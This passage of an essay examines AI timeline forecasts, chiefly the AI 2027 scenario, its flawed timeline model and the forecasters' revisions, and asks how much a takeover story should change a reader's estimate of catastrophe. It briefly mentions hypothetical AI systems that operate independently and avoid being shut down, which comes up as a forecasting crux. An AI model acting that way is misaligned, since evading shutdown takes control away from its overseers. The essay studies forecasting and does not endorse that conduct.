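Part of the model used what METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, calls a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given success rate. The model started with a horizon of 15 minutes. In one version, the horizon first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The times for all the doublings form a series with a finite sum:

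4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

So the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, no matter where it starts. Titotal pointed out that on this curve, an AI that could only manage tasks lasting a nanosecond would reach superhuman coding before the end of 2029. The forecast depended heavily on the 10% figure, but the original model included no uncertainty range for it, and the write-up gave little reason for choosing it.

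The team used two methods, and this was one of two curves in one of them, where they gave it about 40% of the weight. Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, agreed to fix mistakes and paid titotal $500. They still said superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

The critique weakens the scenario less than one might expect, because the scenario wasn't derived from the model. Kokotajlo explained that the team initially chose 2027 because it was his own median, and that they developed the model alongside the scenario and used it largely as a check. When his median moved to 2028 before publication, they considered moving the events back a year but decided that this would take too much work and change little. Scenarios are therefore harder to update than a list of numerical forecasts, since changing one date in a long story can mean rewriting everything after it.

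One member of the team also estimated that the timeline model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario, and thought that almost none of the people who commented on later drafts had looked at the model. None of the reviewers raised titotal's objections. The graphs gave readers an impression of careful modelling, but most of the scrutiny went to the story. A writer can check thoroughly that a plot is consistent and still overlook an arithmetic mistake that makes its dates seem plausible.

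### Forecasts that moved in both directions

The writers have changed their minds repeatedly about when AI will match or exceed the best human experts at virtually all mental work. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives each writer's median, the date by which they thought there was a 50% chance of such an AI existing.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
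|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024, first draft begins | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* published | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts were 11 years apart when they began the first draft and three years apart when they published. Lifland moved much further than Kokotajlo, partly because AI systems did better on tests of research ability than he had expected. He also thinks one change, in mid-2024, came at least partly from spending time with people who expected AI sooner. Working on a story set in 2027 may have had a similar influence, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the new evidence and the people around him.

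After publication, both forecasts moved later. Several newspapers reported this as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027, but the team had never made such a prediction. In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, because the length of tasks that AI systems could complete had grown faster than expected.

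The biggest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution to the speed of research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expected an AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

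The scenario thus did better on this measure than the team's own mathematical model, which they had revised many times since. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026. If METR is right, the Brier score for that forecast is close to the worst possible. But nobody can observe the speed-up directly, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, AI progress might be behind the scenario's timeline.

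Revising a forecast in both directions is a good sign. If a forecaster's estimates always move the same way, the forecaster can predict the next change and should already have made it. But the size of these changes suggests that the team's range of plausible dates should have been wider. Writing a detailed story doesn't prevent too narrow a range, because the story has only one date for each event.

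### Did the stories make the forecasts better?

Kokotajlo writes scenarios and has a better record of forecasting AI than most people, but the scenarios may not be the reason. He had followed the field for about eight years when he wrote the first one, and he later worked at OpenAI. Perhaps he would have forecast just as well by listing his predictions.

He may have succeeded largely because he already expected rapid progress. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other subjects, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test,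 by the end of 2026. The best score was 94% by September. Anyone who expected rapid progress would look good over such a period, whatever method they used.

The predictions are also less independent than their number suggests. If AI improves quickly, then revenue, test scores, spending on chips and political attention will probably all rise together. When *n* predictions have an average correlation of *r* with each other, they contain about as much information as this many independent ones:

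*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the 35 predictions from the 2021 scenario had a correlation of 0.3 with one another, they would provide only about as much evidence as three independent predictions. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is surely well above zero. Of two forecasters who reasoned equally well, one could get most of the 35 right and the other most of them wrong because of a single guess about the pace of AI.

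A selection effect also applies, because people remember the 2021 scenario for how much of it came true. If 20 people had written scenarios that year, the best might have looked impressive through luck alone. Kokotajlo, who wrote the scenario, challenged critics to produce an equally detailed forecast of their own from 2021 that had turned out more accurate. That is a fair reply to anyone who sneers at its mistakes, but so few people wrote such forecasts that having the most accurate one is weak evidence for the method.

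Forecasts made without a story offer a rough comparison with the 2021 scenario. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which comes to 57% with half credit for partial hits. The same calculation gives 67% for the scenario. However, the investors behind the report graded themselves and predicted only a year ahead, while the scenario looked up to three years ahead but included some very easy predictions. Given these differences, the gap of ten percentage points is almost no evidence that writing scenarios improves accuracy.

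Another comparison comes from an online survey in which people forecast AI progress during 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median answer was close on most tests, but about 20 points too low on a test of hacking skill. The participants and *AI 2027* both overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* did better on one question, revenue. Its forecast for OpenAI was close, whereas the participants predicted only about half the combined revenue of the leading AI companies.

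In a proper test, researchers would randomly assign forecasters to write a scenario, list reasons for and against, or simply give probabilities, and then score them on the same questions. The questions should cover several fields, because in a period of rapid AI progress, a method that only made people expect more change would appear to make them better forecasters.

### Looking for a question that would change minds

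Another approach starts from a disagreement and looks for events that would help settle it. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation) by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or its risks. The 11 concerned participants were all such experts, many of them from the community that worries most about AI.

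Over eight weeks, the two groups read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The groups' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would change participants' estimates of the long-term risk.

To see how a crux works, take someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be yes. They say in advance that a yes would lower their estimate to 6.2% and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The numbers fit together because

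0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Someone who decides in advance how much an answer will change their view can't claim afterwards that it supports whatever they already believed. *AI 2027* makes predictions that others can check, but it doesn't specify how much a wrong one should reduce anyone's fear of a takeover.

The groups hardly converged. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

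Even the best cruxes would resolve little of the disagreement. One of the strongest was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that an AI could operate independently and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that, on average, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. So even if all of a scenario's predictions up to 2030 came true, people with views like the participants' might still disagree almost as much about extinction.

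Much of the disagreement came from general beliefs about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the fact that humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction. The two groups also disagreed about how long it would take AI to far surpass humans and whether society would respond in time.

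The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed much less about the distant future. When asked about a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group gave 40%. Some sceptics also considered a 1% risk of extinction high enough to demand a serious response.

The project had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so it can't show how most people would respond. It also had no comparison group that wrote scenarios. But its participants spent far longer on the question than most readers of *AI 2027* will, and at the end a sceptic still put the probability of the catastrophe at 0.12%, while a concerned participant put it at 20%, more than 150 times higher.

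## How far should a story move a reader's estimate?

The sceptics and the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project hardly changed their estimates of AI risk after eight weeks of reading and argument, but some people change their p(doom) a lot after spending an afternoon on *AI 2027*. Whether they should depends on how much evidence the story contains, which can be worked out using probability theory.

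### A story as evidence

A frightening story is evidence of danger only to the extent that people would be less likely to write it, or less able to make it plausible, if the danger were small. Suppose a reader starts with a p(doom) of 10%, so that out of 1,000 possible worlds that look the same to this reader, 100 are heading for an AI catastrophe and 900 are not. If somebody writes a story this convincing in 60% of the doomed worlds and 40% of the safe ones, it exists in 60 doomed worlds and 360 safe ones. A reader who finds it should then put p(doom) at 60 ÷ 420, or about 14%.

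Bayes' theorem gives the same answer more quickly if the reader works with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by a likelihood ratio of 1.5 gives 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6, which is about 14%. If the story is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the ratio is 1 and the estimate shouldn't change. A reader who goes from 10% to 50% has treated the story as nine times as likely if the claim is true, which is a strong claim to make about any piece of writing.

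With a ratio of 1.5, the median sceptic in the forecasting project would go from 0.12% to 0.18%, and the median concerned participant from 20% to 27%. Both would have updated correctly, and the concerned participant's estimate would still be about 150 times the sceptic's.

If every takeover plot had a fatal flaw, even writers who tried hard to produce a consistent one would tend to fail. A story that survives expert criticism is therefore some evidence that a route exists, which is why its ratio can be above 1. It is weaker evidence for a reader who can't spot flaws, because a skilful writer could have hidden them. The same text can therefore justify a larger change in estimate for a computer scientist who has checked it than for someone who was absorbed in the plot.

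People often give weak evidence too much weight. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people clues of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. The participants treated very weak clues as about twice as strong as they were and underreacted to strong ones. They were about right when a clue should have moved them from 50% to 64%. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 should move someone from 50% to 60%, which is close to that point, so the greater danger is overreacting to stories that contain even less evidence. Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in sports betting and stock options, where prices moved too much while the outcome was still far away. Extinction is also a distant outcome, but it differs from these markets because bets on it can never be settled.

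### Facts, routes and feelings

A reader may learn new facts from a story, such as how quickly AI systems have become able to complete longer tasks. Such facts can justify raising or lowering the estimate.

A reader may also come across a route to catastrophe that they had never considered. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from this, having already given every possibility a probability, but real people haven't thought of every possibility. Suppose someone gives 2% to terrorists using AI to make a bioweapon and 1% to an accident with military AI, and considers no other routes, so their total is 3%. They then read about a company that lets its AI systems do their own safety research, and judge catastrophe by that route to be 1% likely. Although nothing about the world has changed, they should raise their total to 4%.

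A more careful reader might have started with the same two routes and added 2% for routes they hadn't thought of, for a total of 5%. The new route comes out of that allowance, so the total should stay at 5%. If they thought the new route alone had a 3% chance, the allowance was too small and the total should rise. Unpacking makes it easy to forget the allowance and count the same danger twice. The same reasoning applies to routes to safety. A reader who had never considered how a company might catch a misaligned AI in time should lower their estimate after reading a believable account of it.

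Sometimes a story frightens a reader who already knew the facts and had already included the scenario in their estimate. The fear seems to give them no reason to change the probability. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made the most careful argument that such a feeling is sometimes a reason to change it.

### Being frightened in advance

Carlsmith's argument relies on the rule that a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely they are to reach each one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* introduces the rule with the witch trials. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. But under the rule, if fleeing is evidence of guilt, staying must be evidence of innocence.

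The earlier example follows this rule. The story exists in 420 of the 1,000 worlds, where the estimate should be 14.3%. In the other 580 worlds nobody manages to write it, and the estimate should fall to 40 ÷ 580, or 6.9%. The weighted average is 10%, where the reader started. So anyone who would worry more after reading a convincing takeover story should worry a little less after learning that good writers tried to write one and failed.

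Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, applied the rule to fear. He had noticed that many people became much more worried when an impressive new system such as GPT-4 came out, even if they had expected AI to improve about that fast. Suppose someone thinks they are equally likely to hold a p(doom) of 40% or 10% in five years, depending on how powerful AI looks by then. Their estimate today should be

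0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

If they say 10% today because nothing frightening has happened yet, they are ignoring something they already expect to learn.

Carlsmith gives an example about GPT-6, which did not exist when he wrote. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If they saw such a system, they would put p(doom) at 50%, and otherwise at 10%, so they should say 42% now. But the system is far off and hard to picture, so they guess that they would say only 20% after seeing it, which makes their current estimate 18%. This mistake could cost them money. They might agree that, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 to them by then, but they will actually value it at $50.

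He had made the same mistake. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together, these figures implied about a 92% chance that things would be fine if such AI were built. But when he imagined facing billions of machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than those odds warranted. He soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

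Carlsmith says his original estimate was too low because he had accepted the arguments without feeling that they were about the real world. When he worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he asked someone there how to imagine an AI killing them, and they answered "whirling knives". He compares himself to soldiers who know before they leave that trenches are horrible, and to people who know they will die but only take it in when a doctor shows them the scan. After GPT-4 came out, he noticed he was surprised by things he had long predicted.

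The rule allows an estimate to change in a predictable direction. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts. A passenger in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall will be big enough to kill them, so they put their chance of dying at 8%. In a mile they will either pass a sign saying there is no waterfall or see no sign. They should expect to see no sign and then raise their estimate to 10%, although they will probably survive. Similarly, someone who thinks powerful AI is likely but probably safe can expect to become more worried as it gets closer.

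However, they can't expect to become much more worried. The chance that an estimate will ever grow to *x* times its present size should be no more than 1 in *x*. Someone at 1% can give themselves at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%, because those futures alone contribute 0.1 × 10% = 1% to the average. The limit also applies to pessimists, so someone who puts p(doom) at 99.99% should be at least 99% sure that they will never fall to 99%.

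### When future fear should count

Carlsmith accepts that expecting to feel afraid is not always a reason to raise an estimate of risk now. People with a phobia of flying know that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate before they board. Predicted fear counts only if it would track evidence, meaning it would be stronger in situations that are more dangerous. To check this, a reader could imagine an AI that is just as capable as the frightening one but has passed every safety test researchers could devise. If they would be equally afraid of it, they are reacting to its power or strangeness, and that part of the fear shouldn't count.

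People who partly trust their future selves can adjust the calculation. Suppose the reader who expects to hold 40% or 10% decides that half of the jump to 40% would be panic. They should replace the 40% with 25%, and their estimate today becomes

0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 10% = 17.5%

Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more than this, because that self will have seen more. He also says a future self who turns out to be calmer deserves the same respect.

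His comparisons with war and death support him less than they seem to. He writes that a journalist may have the accurate casualty count, but that a soldier knows what a casualty means. That is true, but the soldier knows how bad a death is, not how many there will be. Similarly, a person who grasps what extinction would mean has good reason to care more about preventing it, but not to think it more likely. The electric shock experiments, in which fear hardly depended on the odds, are another reason for caution. His example from AI is better. He had used Siri and had every reason to expect that he would one day talk to a computer that simply understood him, but he had failed to imagine it. Filling such a gap in one's picture of the future can change a probability estimate.

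A vivid scenario can let readers rehearse their reaction to the events it describes. But a reader who has just finished the dark ending of *AI 2027* can't easily tell whether they are afraid of the AI system or of the bioweapon. Readers would do better to stop at the point where the company has automated most of its research and ask what they would think if that were in today's news.

Carlsmith also warns against taking the arithmetic too seriously. Few people have a settled p(doom), and his own changes with his mood. If someone's estimate jumps from 0.1% to 10%, they should have thought that jump very unlikely beforehand, but the first number may have been bad. In that case, he thinks it is better to say "oops" than to keep the new estimate low to be consistent.

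### Stories selected for drama

The strongest reason for a catastrophe story to barely change a reader's estimate is that people would write such stories even if AI were going to be safe. Writers, publishers and people on social media tend to pass over futures in which companies fix their AI systems through years of committee work, because those futures make dull stories. If a gripping story about AI killing everyone exists in 95% of the worlds where that happens and 90% of the worlds where it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and a reader who put the probability of catastrophe at 10% should raise it to about 10.5%.

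Someone who reads only catastrophe stories is like a juror who hears only the prosecution. Readers who know their evidence is one-sided can allow for it, but people often don't. Augenblick and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Massey and Wu, which found that people pay too much attention to the content of evidence and too little to the process that produced it. The process that brings stories to readers probably favours alarm, since people in the climate trial were most willing to share the gloomy message.

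Reading more stories can make the problem worse. If ten stories each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and were independent, they would together justify raising an estimate from 10% to 87%. But writers of AI scenarios read each other, use the same forecasts and often consult the same experts. Once a reader has allowed for the first story, the other nine may add very little evidence.

However, selection weakens only what a reader can infer from the story's existence. It doesn't make the facts in the footnotes false, though the writer may have left out facts that point the other way. Writers can also select for plausibility as well as drama, and *AI 2027* went through revisions for plausibility. AI companies have good commercial reasons to publish cheerful visions of the future, which are just as selective.

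The objection is weaker against Carlsmith's argument, which depends on what readers expect to think when they see real systems. But if someone's idea of a powerful AI comes entirely from films, their prediction of how frightened they will be will also come from films.

### Arguing against the story

Readers who suspect that a story has moved their estimate too far can try to correct for it, but knowing about the problem isn't enough. In a 1996 study by Wilson and colleagues, people's estimates moved towards a number they had just considered, an effect known as anchoring. Warning people about the effect and which way it would push their estimates did not reduce it.

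Psychologists have had more success asking people to "consider the opposite". *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this strategy on how people judge new evidence about social issues and form impressions of personality. The clearest numbers come from an earlier study of general knowledge. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and asked how sure they were of their answers. The 68 participants in the main analysis first answered normally, then answered other questions after listing every reason they could think of for and against each answer.

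| | Normal answers | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.246 | 0.209 |

The first Brier score is barely better than the 0.25 participants would have got by saying 50% every time. The questions had known answers, so this experiment, unlike most research on AI messages, shows that people's judgments became more accurate.

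In a second experiment with 200 people, Koriat and colleagues asked for only one or two reasons. When people wrote one reason against their chosen answer, overconfidence fell from 7.4 to 5.2 points. That drop was not statistically significant, though a separate measure of calibration did improve significantly. Writing one reason in favour made almost no difference to overconfidence (9.8 and 9.4). Participants seemed to find contrary reasons harder to produce, and the researchers excluded 11 people who had written mostly supporting ones. A reader of *AI 2027* who writes down one quick objection probably shouldn't expect much benefit.

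The strategy can also work on experts. In Mussweiler and Strack (2000), *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 German car mechanics and dealers and asked what it was worth. He told some that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks and others that he thought it should sell for 5,000. Those who heard the higher figure valued the car at 1,043 marks more on average. When he also asked for arguments against his price, the gap shrank to 347 marks.

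In their second study, 31 students estimated the chances of political events in Germany after considering a figure of 20% or 80%. Listing arguments for an event raised the estimates and listing arguments against it lowered them, but neither significantly changed the gap between students given the high figure and those given the low one. So a list of objections can push an estimate down whether or not it was too high. Mussweiler and Strack warn that people who correct for an influence that never existed can spoil an accurate judgment. A reader whom the story hardly affected could therefore end up too calm after listing objections.

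### Reading a different scenario

Explaining a second outcome can undo the effect of explaining the first. In Hirt and Markman's first experiment, 307 students read about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, then judged how taking risks relates to success in the job. The scale ran from 1 (risk-takers do much worse) through 7 (no relationship) to 13 (risk-takers do much better). Students who explained nothing averaged 8.24. Those who explained why risk-takers might do worse averaged 5.87, and those who explained why risk-takers might do better averaged 10.12. When students explained two possibilities, the averages were between 8.24 and 8.93, regardless of which two they explained or in what order.

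The second explanation returned people to the answer they would have given without any explanation, which may have been wrong. The cases contained no relationship between risk and success, so an answer based on them alone would have been 7. Likewise, a hopeful scenario might cancel the effect of a frightening one and leave a reader with their earlier p(doom), sensible or not.

These students also wrote their explanations, so someone who only reads a second scenario may benefit less. A reader who compares several scenarios should also check that the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 100%, because those given by Tetlock's experts did not. Nobody knows whether the people who lowered their estimates after seeing counterarguments in the first AI Impacts poll became more accurate.

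### Writing down an estimate first

Recording a p(doom) before reading seems an obvious precaution, because people remember their earlier opinions badly. Wolfe and Williams (2018) found that after people read a one-sided text, they tended to remember their earlier beliefs as closer to their current ones than they had been. Someone who moves from 5% to 20% may sincerely think they started at about 15%, and so never ask what changed their estimate.

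But people may also defend an estimate once they have written it down. In an experiment reported in *Information Processing and Commitment* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2018), people who wrote down a first estimate before getting more information ended up with substantially less accurate beliefs. They neglected information that challenged the estimate, apparently because they wanted to be consistent. This is a serious problem if a scenario contains good evidence. If it contains mostly drama, holding to the first estimate might protect a reader, but readers can't know in advance which kind of scenario they will get.

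A reader could reduce this drawback by also writing down what would change their mind and by how much, as the participants in the forecasting project did with their cruxes. Ebersole argues in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* that people often reinterpret awkward evidence once they have seen it, and that deciding beforehand how to judge it may make that harder.

Readers can also test their knowledge before they read a scenario. *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text on a complex topic* (2025) reports that people judged their own knowledge more accurately if they had taken a test with feedback before reading. Warning them that the topic was complex did not change their confidence. Someone about to read *AI 2027* might first answer a few factual questions about current AI systems and check the answers, which could show them how much of their p(doom) is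 guesswork.

### Taking the story apart

A reader can also give each step of a scenario its own probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiply them. This guards against the conjunction fallacy. Carlsmith also found the flaw in his 5% estimate this way. Once he had separately estimated the chance that advanced AI would be built, he could see how safe he was claiming it would be.

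However, small changes in the estimate for each step can change the result a lot. Raising each of six steps from 80% to 90% doubles the product, from 26% to 53%, and few people can say which of those figures is right for a step in an AI takeover. The product also covers only one route to catastrophe. No trial seems to have tested whether breaking a scenario into steps makes estimates of AI risk more accurate.

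Even the better-tested remedies have modest effects. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of teaching people to avoid biases, with 10,941 participants. On average, the teaching reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations, but every trial had an unclear or high risk of methodological problems. Some biases seemed hard to overcome, including the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture, which makes the wrong answer to the Linda problem tempting. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) includes 32 experiments on warnings, training and feedback, of which 23 took place in laboratories and only 5 in the field.

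One of the more encouraging field studies used computer games to give people practice and feedback on their mistakes. Sellier and colleagues (2019) found that the trained participants made better decisions in a later case exercise, apparently because they were less inclined to look only for evidence that confirmed their first idea. Readers can't get that kind of feedback on p(doom), but they could practise on AI forecasts that can be checked within months.
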